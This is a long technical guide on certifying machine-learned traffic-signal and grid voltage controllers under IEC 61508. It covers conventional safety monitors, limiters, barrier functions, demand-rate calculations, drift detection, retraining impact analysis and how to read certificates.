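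Evidence for the claimed rate is harder to find for a learned controller than for a conventional one. IEC accepts operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database of generic equipment. No such database covers a newly trained network, and a conventional reliability analysis has no failure rates for its weights. Simulator results aren't on the list, so that leaves operating experience. A modest claim needs little of it. By the 3 ÷ p rule, claiming a rate of one dangerous command in 1,000 hours requires 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, or about four months at one junction. The owner can collect these hours with the monitor already in place, as long as somebody counts the commands it blocks.

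Analysts can identify the failure modes from the network's outputs, without knowing why the weights produce them. The crossroads network can fail only by choosing a stage too early, never choosing it, switching too often, or choosing stages in an order that lets a queue build up. A voltage controller with thirty continuous outputs is much harder to analyse, because a combination of settings can be dangerous even if each setting is acceptable by itself.

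Lundteigen describes a related rule in layers of protection analysis, a method for dividing risk reduction among several safeguards. Analysts can credit the ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten, and they can't credit it at all if its own failure started the event. An owner therefore can't rely on the network to clear a queue that the network allowed to form.

### What counts as separate and independent

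The 1997 draft sets five tests for safeguards that analysts want to treat as independent. IEC wrote them for safety systems that share a risk reduction, but they also suit a controller and its monitor:

| Test | Crossroads network and safeguarding unit | Voltage controller and its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| They reach the result in different ways | Pass: one estimates future queues, the other compares lamps with a table | Pass if the monitor uses fixed limits or a power-flow calculation |
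| They use different types of equipment | Pass if the processors differ in design | Fail if both are programs on the same servers |
| They share no part or supply whose failure could disable both dangerously | Depends on the cabinet's power supply | Fail if both use the same voltage measurements |
| They share no operating, maintenance or test procedure | Fail if a technician loads both data files by the same procedure | Fail if one team updates both by the same procedure |
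| Foreseeable physical damage can't disable both | Depends on the layout of the cabinet | Fail if both are in one server room |

Few real installations pass every test for independence. IEC 61508 still lets analysts treat two systems as independent if they can show that a joint failure is sufficiently unlikely compared with the required integrity. At the crossroads, losing the shared power supply disables both devices, but it also turns off the lamps, so it can't produce two conflicting greens. This argument fails for two programs on one server if the last voltage settings stay in force after the server stops.

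### Supervising the crossroads network

TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, offers three architectures for containing a learned component: a conventional backup that takes over, a supervisor that restricts the component's choices, and several learned components with a vote. A junction can combine the first two. One decision might go like this:

1. The network scores the four stages at −48, −52, −61 and −70, so it prefers stage 1.
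2. A short conventional program, the limiter, removes every stage that would break a rule. The side road has been waiting for 70 seconds, and the rule is that such a movement comes next. Only stage 4 remains.
3. The limiter requests the highest-scoring stage that is left, which here is the one the network rated worst.
4. The roadside equipment carries out the change and checks the lamps, as it would for any request.
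5. A supervisor program records the override. If a detector has failed, or if overrides exceed a preset number per hour, it switches to the 90-second fixed-time plan.
6. The current green runs to its minimum, the clearance time follows, and the fixed-time plan begins.

The rule has to apply at 70 seconds to keep every wait below two minutes. Suppose each stage needs a minimum green of 10 seconds and a change of 5. In the worst case, another stage has just begun when the side road becomes due, and two more movements have been waiting longer. These three stages take 45 seconds. The next decision may be up to 5 seconds away, so the limiter has to act at

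120 − 45 − 5 = 70 seconds

If each change takes 10 seconds because of pedestrians, the figure falls to 55.

HSE distinguishes interlocks, which block a dangerous control action, from trips, which respond when equipment leaves its safe limits. An interlock resets itself, as does the limiter, which stops restricting the network once the side road has had its turn. A trip should not reset itself without adequate justification, so the fixed-time plan should normally stay in force until someone has found the cause of the trip. Otherwise the junction could switch repeatedly between a failing network and its backup. HSE also expects a protection system to indicate every demand, so the certifier can count the demands, on which the claimed failure rate depends.

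### Supervising a voltage controller

Fixed limits on each output work less well on a grid. TR 5469 warns that they usually don't suit a system whose state responds to commands with a delay, because the system can be heading for a dangerous state it has not yet reached. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to prevent the danger.

Suppose the voltage in part of a 400 kV grid must stay below 420 kV. The backup needs 10 seconds to connect a reactor, during which the voltage may rise by 0.4 kV a second. A generator may also trip at the worst moment and raise the voltage by 6 kV, about as much as the Granada trip did. The backup has to take over at

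420 − 10 × 0.4 − 6 = 410 kV

The learned controller can then work below that threshold as follows:

1. Every five minutes, it proposes settings for generators, transformers and reactors.
2. Conventional code restricts each setting to the range that the plant allows.
3. A power-flow program calculates the resulting voltages, both for the present grid and for the loss of any single line.
4. A barrier function checks how quickly the voltage would approach 410 kV. The margin is 410 minus the voltage, and the rule is that one command may use up no more than half of it.
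5. If a command fails a check, the monitor discards it and tries the backup controller's proposal instead.
6. Between commands, the monitor reads the measured voltage every second and switches to the backup at 410 kV.

At 400 kV the margin is 10 kV, so the next command may raise the voltage to 405 kV at most. The two after that may raise it to 407.5 and then 408.75 kV. The controller can change the voltage quickly in the middle of the range but only slowly near the edge, and no sequence of permitted commands reaches 410 kV. This holds only if the power-flow predictions are accurate and nothing else moves the voltage, which is why step 6 is necessary. TR 5469 adds that barrier functions tend to be conservative and don't actively bring a system back to safer conditions. It therefore suggests using them to trigger a switch to conventional control.

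*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) redraws this architecture for process plants and describes the backup as an action to achieve a safe state and "not much more". This suits the paper's example of a pressure vessel with a shutdown valve. A grid has to keep running, so its backup must be a complete voltage controller, such as a conventional regulator at each generator and a fixed order for connecting reactors.

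### How often the monitor has to act

For a safety monitor, a demand is a dangerous command. Lundteigen gives the basic formula:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability that the monitor fails on demand

If the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000, the hazard rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour. A new model that issues one every 10 hours raises it to 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵. The table adds a network at the limit of what an owner may claim:

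| One dangerous command in | Demands a year on one monitor | Mode | Hazardous events an hour | Hazardous events a year at 5,000 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.09 | Low-demand | 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 |
| 1,000 hours | 8.8 | High-demand | 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 |
| 10 hours | 876 | High-demand | 10⁻⁵ | 438 |

The monitor is the same in every row, so an owner who replaces the network can increase the risk a hundredfold without changing any certified equipment. With the worst network, the risk returns to 10⁻⁷ only if the monitor misses no more than one command in a million.

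A certificate based on PFD doesn't cover the last two rows. Suppose technicians test the monitor once a year and its certificate gives a PFD of 10⁻⁴. This corresponds to a dangerous failure rate of

2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 8,760 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

When demands are rare, technicians will probably find and repair a failed monitor before the next demand. But if a dangerous command arrives every 10 hours, the next one comes long before the annual test, so nearly every monitor failure leads to a hazardous event. The relevant measure is therefore PFH, which is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour here. Self-tests help only if they run much more often than demands arrive, and HSE notes that high-demand systems depend heavily on how often these tests run.

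For broken hardware, the PFH is also an upper limit on the hazard rate if the first hazardous event reveals the fault and someone repairs it. The PFH does not limit the rate of hazards from commands that a working monitor misses because its rule doesn't cover them. These misses increase in proportion to the number of dangerous commands, and hardware failure data don't include them. To show by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous command in 10,000, designers need 30,000 representative dangerous commands without a miss. A network that issues one every 1,000 hours would take 30 million hours to supply them, so the designers have to generate the commands artificially or keep the rule simple enough to check completely.

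A person is a much weaker monitor. Myklebust and colleagues recommend a human supervisor as a way to gain trust in the AI, but HSE typically assumes an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. If a dispatch tool gives dangerous advice once every 1,000 hours, an operator who misses one case in ten lets a hazardous event through about every 14 months. HSE also treats an alarm system, including its operator, as safety-related if the owner claims it fails less than one time in ten.

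### Hazards that no simple limit catches

A monitor can only enforce rules that someone has written, and a rule about a single command or measurement cannot cover some hazards. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods that label individual states as safe or unsafe can miss a vehicle whose average speed over a stretch of road is too high, so it labels whole sequences instead. A waiting timer is a simple rule about a sequence and works well for the side road, but a queue near a railway is harder to handle.

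Take the junction 40 metres beyond a level crossing, where six cars fit and the seventh stands on the track. Cars arrive every 5 seconds. A monitor detects the queue and demands a green, but another stage has just begun, so the green is 15 seconds away. Each car then moves off 2 seconds after the one in front, so the sixth starts to move after

15 + 6 × 2 = 27 seconds

If the monitor reacts when the second car stops, the seventh arrives 25 seconds later and has to stop on the track. The monitor must therefore react to the first car, when the seventh is still 30 seconds away. But a monitor that requires a green light whenever one car arrives is itself largely controlling the junction. It may be better to stop the cars before the crossing, which requires another signal and an agreement with the railway.

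Oscillation is difficult because the danger lies in several controllers together. Suppose three neighbouring power plants have learned voltage controllers, and each tries to correct the whole error by itself. Each plant's monitor allows changes of up to 5 kV and voltages between 390 and 410 kV. If the voltage starts 1 kV too high, each plant lowers it by 1, and it ends up 2 kV too low. The errors continue as

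+1, −2, +4, −8, +7, −8, +7 …

The 5 kV limit stops the swings from growing indefinitely, but they settle into a permanent oscillation of 15 kV peak-to-peak, and no monitor detects a violation. The barrier rule doesn't help if each monitor predicts only the effect of its own plant's command.

A central program could detect the pattern, but it would also need a suitable response. If it switches only one plant to a fixed setting, the other two still overcorrect and the voltage keeps swinging by 3 kV either side of the target, so it has to switch two. The hazard analysis and the tests must therefore cover the whole group.

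### Shared sensors and weak backups

The multiplication in the demand-rate formula is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does, which isn't true if they share a sensor. If a shared voltage sensor sticks at a low value, the network raises the voltage and the monitor doesn't detect the problem. If that sensor has the same failure rate as the position sensor described earlier, 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, the hazard rate is at least 21 times the calculated 10⁻⁷, however good the monitor is. If the monitor has its own sensor, a stuck sensor on the network's side only adds to the demands on the monitor.

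The controller and the monitor can also share an assumption. In an earlier example, cars crossed the stop line every 2 seconds in the simulator but every 2.5 seconds on the street. If the engineers at the level crossing use the simulator's figure to design the monitor, they expect the sixth car to move after 27 seconds, but it takes 30. The seventh car arrives just then, so even the monitor that reacts to the first car has no margin left.

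Backup controllers have a different weakness, which is that they take over under the worst conditions. Suppose tests at randomly chosen hours show that a backup loses control of the voltage one time in 1,000. On the grid it takes over only when the voltage has already reached 410 kV, and there it may fail one time in ten. With one handover in 1,000 hours, the hazard rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴ per hour

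and not the 10⁻⁶ that the average test result suggests. Engineers should therefore start the backup's tests from recorded handovers, or from simulated ones if there are too few records.

The fixed-time plan at the crossroads has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it gives a road 20 seconds of green in each 90-second cycle, ten cars get through at 2 seconds each. If eight more arrive per cycle and 20 are already waiting when the network hands over, the queue shrinks by two cars per cycle and takes 15 minutes to clear. At 2.5 seconds a car, only eight get through and the queue never clears. The plan still prevents the side road from being held at red indefinitely, but it can't be relied on to keep a queue off a motorway.

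### When the monitor does most of the work

TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it mimics the limiter, which removes the reason for having it. The 70-second rule comes close to doing this. In the 90-second fixed-time plan, a stage with 15 seconds of green spends 75 seconds at red, so the rule would override even that plan in every cycle. In heavy traffic on all approaches, the limiter would often choose the next stage, and the network would control little. The network could still save time at night, when most approaches are empty. A buyer should therefore ask for performance figures measured with the limiter on.

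Recent experiments measure some of this trade-off, mainly with limits built into the learned policy. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained for 16 junctions. The limits were an average queue of 50 vehicles, a longest wait of 120 seconds and at least 80 per cent of baseline throughput. Before each action, the controller uses learned models of the traffic to predict whether a learned measure of congestion will fall enough. The paper reports a safety rate of 95.2 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for PPO, a standard training method, and a higher reward than PPO.

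This comparison doesn't show how much the safety limits alone reduce the reward, because the controller also uses traffic forecasts and learned models that could raise it. The remaining 4.8 per cent is far above one in 10,000, and the limits apply to expected values, so individual drivers can wait longer than 120 seconds. The check also relies on learned models, so an assessor couldn't accept it as a conventional monitor.

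*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (Satheesh and Powell, 2025) describes a controller trained with limits on how long a light may stay green and how often the controller may skip a light or a stage. The training program subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, and increases the penalty per violation while the estimated total exceeds the permitted amount. On three real-world datasets, the method outperformed three others by 10 to 13 per cent. This suggests that constraints need not reduce performance, though the method also differs from the others in how it estimates violations, so the constraints may not explain the gain. The finished policy can still break a limit, because training only discourages violations.

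In 2021, Thanh Long Vu and colleagues took a similar approach to emergency load shedding on power grids. They added a barrier function to the reward, so that the penalty grows without limit as the voltage approaches its bound. In simulations of the 39-bus grid, voltage recovered better than with ordinary training. Here too, the barrier shapes the policy during training but doesn't block bad commands once the controller is running.

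None of these three experiments tests a conventional monitor around a finished network, which is the arrangement a certifier has to judge. The certifier needs to know how many dangerous commands the network issues per hour, what share of them the monitor stops, and how much its interventions reduce performance. Constrained training can still help by making dangerous commands rarer. If they fall from one every 10 hours to one every 1,000 hours, the monitor has a hundredth as many to stop, and the certifier can confirm the improvement from the monitor's log without having to trust the training method.

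### Whether the learned controller is a safety problem at all

In their European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL) paper *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that AI in such systems is often more a reliability concern than a safety concern. They think too much research tries to make the AI itself safe, which restricts what it can do and may never produce enough evidence that it is safe. Owners usually want AI for better performance, so conventional equipment can handle safety.

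The preferred case is a plant that already has an independent safety function and a working conventional controller. Engineers add the AI and a monitor that selects, in each control cycle, whether the AI or the conventional controller runs the plant. Because the monitor checks the plant's state rather than the AI's commands, it can allow commands that a conventional algorithm would reject and intervene only when the plant approaches a limit. If the monitor fails, the independent safety function still acts, so the monitor only has to prevent unnecessary shutdowns.

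This describes conflicting greens at the crossroads very well, because the safeguarding unit was there before the network. The supplier mainly has to show that the new equipment doesn't interfere with the unit, which is far easier than showing that 580 weights are safe.

Reliability and safety are harder to separate once the demand rate is considered. Winther and Fredriksen assume that the old controller triggers the safety function no more often than is acceptable, and they use the monitor to keep the demand rate acceptable. But whatever limits the demand rate also limits the hazard rate. If the owner claims that the AI, monitor and old controller together cause fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the combination becomes safety-related under IEC 61508. Even unnecessary shutdowns can affect safety, because flashing signals no longer separate crossing traffic.

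The argument also depends on a simple safety function being available. For cars, Winther and Fredriksen suggest replacing AI lane-keeping with a cable in the road that the car can follow. This would be easy to certify, but somebody would have to lay the cable in every road. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. At the level crossing, the extra signal before the track corresponds to the cable, and the owner has to decide whether to pay for it.

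Where no independent safety function exists, Winther and Fredriksen require support for three claims. The monitor must detect trouble and hand over before the system becomes unsafe. The old controller must be able to avoid the unsafe state from the point of handover. Neither the AI nor the monitor may be able to make the old controller fail. They consider this workable in many situations, depending on how fast the system can change state. A reservoir that takes an hour to overflow leaves plenty of time to switch, while a voltage controller may have only seconds. In Spain in April 2025, 19 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the next large one, enough for a backup that needs 10 seconds to connect a reactor. The trip after that came one second later, too soon for the same backup to act between the two.

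## Handling retraining, drift and learning in service

The certifier of the crossroads network approves one specific file of 580 weights. The owner will eventually want a different file, because the traffic has changed or training methods have improved. Replacing a worn contact in a relay is maintenance, but software "is always modified", according to the draft of Part 3 for the first edition (IEC, 1997). Even a routine yearly retraining therefore falls under the rules for modifications.

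### What the standard requires when software changes

Clause 7.8 of Part 3 covers modification. The 1997 draft has these steps, and the assessors' guide by The 61508 Association follows much the same ones for the 2010 edition:

1. Someone with the authority to do so issues a request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect.
2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis to determine whether they need a new hazard analysis and which lifecycle phases they have to repeat.
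3. The developers plan the work, including the staff, their competence, the tests and how much of the system to validate again.
4. They return to the appropriate phase and repeat every later one.
5. They record the change and the results of the new checks.

IEC's examples of reasons include a modified use of the equipment, so changed traffic is a legitimate reason to retrain.

How much work a change takes depends mostly on step 2. In the first edition of Part 7, IEC (2000) gives three possible outcomes: engineers reverify only the changed module, all affected modules, or the complete system. The 1997 draft highly recommends reverifying all affected modules from SIL 2 upwards, and revalidating the complete system at SIL 3 and 4. The 2010 edition adds regression validation as an alternative to complete revalidation. In regression validation, engineers repeat earlier tests to find out whether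 anything that used to work has stopped working. IEC lists new requirements on regression testing among the changes in the third edition.

Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis but doesn't explain how to do one. They consider the analysis extremely difficult and costly without traceability, which trained weights lack. They also report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months or even years.

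The 61508 Association also expects the plan to cover every installed copy. A city with 5,000 junctions therefore needs a record of which weights run in each cabinet, and a way to find any cabinet that missed the update.

### Why impact analysis is hard for a network

Three changes to the crossroads controller show the difference:

| Change | Phase to return to | What to check again | Operating hours that still count |
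|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix in the inference code | Coding | The changed module, then the system with long queues | Those from days without long queues |
| Retraining on a year of new traffic | Training data and reward, or the hazard analysis if the traffic brings new hazards | Every property and test | None for the network |
| Learning in service | None, because nobody releases a version | Everything, after every change | None for the network |

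The inference code is the ordinary program that applies the weights. Suppose it stores each vehicle count in four bits, which can hold only 0 to 15, so a queue of 16 reaches the network as 0. The fix changes one line. An engineer can show from the code that the change matters only when some lane holds 16 or more vehicles, and can confirm by computer that the old and new programs give the same output for all other inputs.

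Retraining leaves the program unchanged but can change all 580 weights. Each of the 32 hidden units receives all thirteen inputs and contributes to all four scores. If training adjusts a unit because traffic has changed on one approach, the scores also shift in situations where that approach is empty. Even a small shift can change which stage the network picks. If the old network scored stage 1 at −48 and stage 2 at −52, and retraining lowers the first score by 3 and raises the second by 2, the network switches to stage 2. No part of the network can be shown to be unaffected, so only the most expensive of IEC 61508's three outcomes remains.

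Developers can make part of the network something like a module by restricting which parameters retraining can change. In the last layer, each stage's score has its own 33 parameters. If retraining changes only the 33 for stage 4, the other three scores stay the same for every input, so the controller's choice can change only to or from stage 4. This provides an impact analysis, though the network will probably adapt less well than with full retraining.

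Otherwise the developers have to compare what the two networks do. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases. A good average can hide many of them. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that updating the language model Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 72.74 to 72.91 per cent, but 10.27 per cent of all answers went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right. Language models aren't controllers, and the rate for a signal network could be much lower or higher. But the example supports the advice in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) against releasing an update merely because it improves average benchmark performance.

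Image classifiers show two further effects. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) finds that adding classes shrinks the margins between the existing ones, which makes flips more likely. Something similar could happen at the crossroads if a bus lane adds a fifth stage. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that a new model can also be less robust, so a small disturbance that was harmless before now causes an error. Developers who retrain a voltage controller should therefore also repeat the tests that use noisy readings.

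At the crossroads, nobody knows the right signal stage for every situation, so the developers can't count negative flips in general. They can count violations of written rules, and they can list every input for which the old and new networks choose different stages. Running both networks on all 3.6 trillion inputs takes about twelve weeks on one computer. An assessor should ask for that list before reading any performance figures.

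For continuous inputs, an old proof can speed up the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that checks an updated network of the same layout by starting from the splits that worked for the old one. In the earlier example, it would start with the queue already divided at 10 and 15 vehicles, but it would still have to calculate new bounds. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) instead try to prove that a pruned and retrained network behaves like the validated original, with guarantees for large parts of the input space. This suits a compressed network, but retraining on new traffic is supposed to change some decisions, so the developers would first have to specify where the two networks must agree.

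A network that learns in service could change its weights after every decision, 17,280 times a day at each junction. Nobody can authorise each change or analyse weights that don't exist yet. TR 5469 gives a robot that learns individually as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, and contrasts it with regular updates that people manage through a process. Very limited learning could still fit the standard. If the software may adjust only one number within fixed limits, such as the time between departing cars within a range of 1.8 to 3 seconds, developers can treat that number as a fourteenth input and verify the whole range before release.

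### How traffic and grids drift

A controller can become unsuitable even if its weights stay the same. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs stop resembling the training data, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right output changes.

A new housing estate causes data drift. A side road that rarely had more than five cars waiting now has fifteen every morning, so the network receives combinations of side-road and main-road queues that training hardly covered. A new bus lane can cause concept drift, because the detector counts a bus as one vehicle. If a bus needs 5 seconds to cross the stop line and a car needs 2, three waiting buses need 15 seconds of green and three cars need 6, but the network receives the number 3 in both cases.

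On a grid, a rising share of solar and battery inverters can cause both. Demand on the transmission grid at noon falls below anything in the training data. The inverters also displace conventional generators that helped hold the voltage steady, so the same command has a larger effect. As a rough rule, connecting a reactor lowers the voltage by

voltage × reactor rating ÷ short-circuit power

where short-circuit power measures how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage. At 400 kV, a 100 Mvar reactor lowers the voltage by 4 kV if the short-circuit power is 10,000 MVA, and by 6 kV if it is 6,700 MVA. A network trained on the stronger grid will overcorrect on the weaker one.

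Conventional safety equipment also depends on old assumptions. The backup voltage controller described earlier had to take over at 410 kV. If the grid becomes one and a half times as sensitive, the voltage can rise by 0.6 kV a second instead of 0.4, and a generator trip can add 9 kV instead of 6, so the threshold falls to

420 − 10 × 0.6 − 9 = 405 kV

The owner therefore has to recalculate such limits regularly, even if nobody retrains the learned controller.

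TR 5469 gives no figures for how much drift degrades performance. For conventional signals, M. C. Bell and R. D. Bretherton estimated in 1986 that a fixed-time plan gets about 3 per cent worse each year as traffic changes. The network's fallback at the crossroads is such a plan, so it would be roughly 15 per cent worse after five years without revision.

### Detecting drift and responding to it

The simplest method compares recent inputs with old ones. Suppose 200 vehicles leave the side road between 7 and 8 on a normal weekday, give or take 20, and the housing estate adds another 20. If the alarm threshold is three standard errors above the old average, the change typically reaches it after

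(3 × 20 ÷ 20)² = 9 mornings

or nearly two weeks. An increase of 10 vehicles takes 36 mornings, more than seven weeks. A lower threshold would be faster but would cause more false alarms. Even at three standard errors, chance alone sets off about seven alarms each time a city checks 5,000 junctions.

Engineers can't detect the bus-lane problem from input counts, so they also need to compare predictions with outcomes. In the training example, the network scored a choice at −48, and what happened next suggested −41. Such errors should average close to zero while traffic behaves as it did in training. If queues are persistently longer than predicted, something has changed. The comparison is imperfect because it uses the network's own next score, which may be wrong in the same way. TR 5469 also mentions the early drift detection method (EDDM), which checks whether errors are occurring closer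 together, but this requires a reliable way to recognise an error.

A third signal is the number of dangerous commands that the safety monitor blocks. If the network issues one per 1,000 hours at each junction, a fleet of 5,000 junctions averages five an hour, and a doubling across the fleet reaches three standard errors in about two hours. A single junction averages only nine a year, so the same doubling takes about a year to detect there. If every junction learns separately, the owner loses the fast fleet-wide signal.

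*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends responding to an alarm by diagnosing the cause, restricting or updating the system, and then validating it again. If the inputs have left the verified range, the controller should switch to its conventional backup at once, without waiting for the diagnosis. If the drift is slow and stays within that range, the controller can keep running with its limits in place while engineers investigate.

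The cause of drift should be identified before anyone retrains the controller. TR 5469 lists a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as one cause. If a new sensor reads 2 kV too low, retraining would teach the neural network to compensate for a fault that a technician could fix by recalibrating the sensor. Recalibration also needs an impact analysis, but it does not change the network's weights.

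### Four ways to manage updates

The last column applies to the fleet of 5,000 junctions, which accumulates 43.8 million hours a year:

| Option | Evidence it keeps | Evidence it throws away | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | All proofs, tests and operating history | None at once, but the history becomes less relevant as traffic changes | 43.8 million more each year |
| Retrain yearly under an approved plan | The approved method and test cases | Old test results, proofs and operating history | Back to zero each year |
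| Run old and new side by side | The old model's history while it stays in control | None until the switch, then the same as for retraining | The new model starts at zero when it takes control |
| Confine learning to functions without safety effect | Everything about the safety functions | Any safety claim for the learned part | The safety equipment keeps all of its hours |

Freezing the network is the easiest option to certify, and it works well where conditions change slowly. Drift weakens a safety argument based on operating history, but it doesn't invalidate a check that covers every possible input to the network.

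With yearly retraining, that argument is of little use. If all junctions receive new weights on 1 January, the new network doesn't reach the 30 million hours for SIL 3 until early September, even on the generous assumption that the junctions are independent. The argument then supports the network for less than four months before the next retraining. The network has no operating history in January, so the argument can't justify installing it.

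A supplier might try to save part of the old record by replaying the year's 31.5 billion logged decisions through the new network, which takes less than nine hours at a million decisions a second. Suppose the choice differs only once in 10,000 decisions. After the first difference, the rest of that day's log is no longer valid for the new network, because another choice would have left other queues. If the differences are spread evenly, the share of days without any is

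0.9999¹⁷²⁸⁰ ≈ 18%

The days on which retraining changed nothing contain about 7.8 million hours that apply to both networks. Because the supplier selected only these days, the hours provide no evidence about the other 82 per cent of days and can't support a claim for the new network as a whole.

An approved change plan makes retraining more predictable. In its comments on modification, TR 5469 suggests defining a "model change protocol" during safety planning that covers foreseeable triggers and the action for each. For the crossroads, the protocol could fix the network's layout and reward, specify which new data the developers may use, and list the checks that every new weights file must pass. It should also specify when to install an update, for example at night while the fixed-time plan runs, and how to detect a failed one. Adding a fifth signal stage would fall outside the protocol because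 it would change the network's layout and possibly the hazards. The suggestion appears in an annex for class I components, so a supplier with class II weights needs the assessor's agreement to rely on it. Each update still needs an authorised request.

The supplier can prepare the safety case for such updates. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking the claims that a change may reopen and estimating in advance the cost of renewing their evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds claims that compare each version with the previous one. These comparisons also need a fixed limit, because if the plan allows each version to be up to 2 per cent worse than its predecessor, the tenth update can be 22 per cent worse than the original.

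In side-by-side operation, the new network receives the real inputs while the old one controls the signals. This can safely reveal unexpected choices, but not how traffic would have responded to them. Agreement between the two networks is weak evidence if both learned from the same simulator, since they may share its errors. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions methods that keep both models and choose between their answers case by case. For a controller, the pair and the rule for choosing would form a new element with no operating history.

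Learning in service is realistic only in the fourth option, which corresponds to usage level D. A traffic forecast for planning roadworks could keep learning without affecting the signals. The crossroads network could do so only where it qualifies for level D, which the owner can keep checking against the monitor's log. If interventions become more frequent after learning begins, the network doesn't qualify, and the owner has to stop the learning and reload the last released weights.

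## What a certificate can say and what the law requires

Private companies issue IEC 61508 certificates, and suppliers usually obtain one because a buyer's contract requires it. Each time an owner retrains a learned controller, the supplier has to establish whether the old certificate still applies. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also set legal requirements for some of these controllers, and having an IEC 61508 certificate doesn't satisfy them.

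### Who issues certificates

IEC writes the standard but, in its foreword, leaves certification to independent bodies and accepts no responsibility for their services. The best known in functional safety are the German TÜV companies, which are separate firms, and the American companies exida and UL. Their assessors read the developers' documents, question the staff, witness some tests and write a report. The certification body bases its certificate on that report. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment but not a certificate, so a utility may also accept a report from a competent assessor who does not issue certificates.

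National accreditation bodies check the certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, and approve them only for particular certification schemes. In Germany, DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-11190-01-02* (2024) lists a functional safety scheme based on the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. In the United States, ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* for UL covers schemes for functional safety and autonomy. It was valid only with a current scope document and expired on 1 December 2025, so a buyer would have to ask for its successor.

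The scope of accreditation matters for learned controllers. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, exida offers to certify machine-learning models but says its strategy for doing so is still in development. It also says its accreditation doesn't yet cover the scheme, though it plans to change that. A certificate under such a scheme may rest on careful work, but no accreditation body has checked the scheme itself.

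### Reading a certificate

This invented certificate covers the safeguarding unit at the crossroads:

| Entry | Example | What the buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Certified element | Safeguarding unit, board revision C | The network that chooses the stages is a different element |
| Function | Ends normal operation within 200 milliseconds of a conflicting green | Long waits and queues near a railway are not included |
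| Grade | SC 3, PFH 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | The unit uses a fifth of the SIL 3 limit, and the rest of the function has to fit into the remainder |
| Software | Firmware 4.2 | The cabinet runs this version |
| Standard | IEC 61508, 2010 edition | The contract asks for the same edition |
| Conditions of use | Safety manual, issue 7 | The installation meets every condition, such as test intervals and separate power supplies |
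| Evidence | Number and date of the assessment report | The supplier will let the buyer read the report |

The safety manual deserves the most time, because the grade lapses if the user ignores the manual's conditions. For example, a manual might require a yearly test of the lamp-monitoring circuit, and a city that tests every three years can't rely on the PFH in the table.

A certificate for the network itself would need further entries. It should identify the network by a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the file's 580 numbers changes. "Firmware 4.2" would not be enough, because a technician can load new weights without changing the firmware. The certificate should also state the range of inputs that the assessor accepted, and the safety manual should specify what takes over outside that range.

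Some certificates cover no product. TÜV Rheinland (2024) certified how embeX, a German engineering company, manages functional safety. The certificate is valid until 31 July 2027 and states that it doesn't replace certification of specific systems. A vendor of learned controllers could truthfully advertise such a certificate even if no assessor had examined its controllers.

### Certificates for products that involve machine learning

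A single web search for certificates covering machine learning found none for a learned component in traffic or grid control. Such a certificate may exist, because the search did not include the registers of the TÜV companies or exida. The examples it found in other fields mostly concern the equipment around a trained network.

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, TÜV Nord certified aiWare4, a processor design for running neural networks, to ASIL B. This is the second-lowest of four grades in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Carmakers run their own networks on the design, and the certificate almost certainly does not cover those networks. The equivalent at the crossroads would be a certified processor running 580 uncertified weights. Similarly, the certificate for Nvidia's converter TensorRT covers the tool and not the networks it converts.

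Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* presents a development environment from Neuron Automation that combines T3 certification with AI support up to SIL 3. A buyer should ask whether the certificate covers the AI or only the conventional tools that process its suggestions. Either way, the AI helps engineers write the safety function and doesn't run inside it, which corresponds to usage level B1 or B2.

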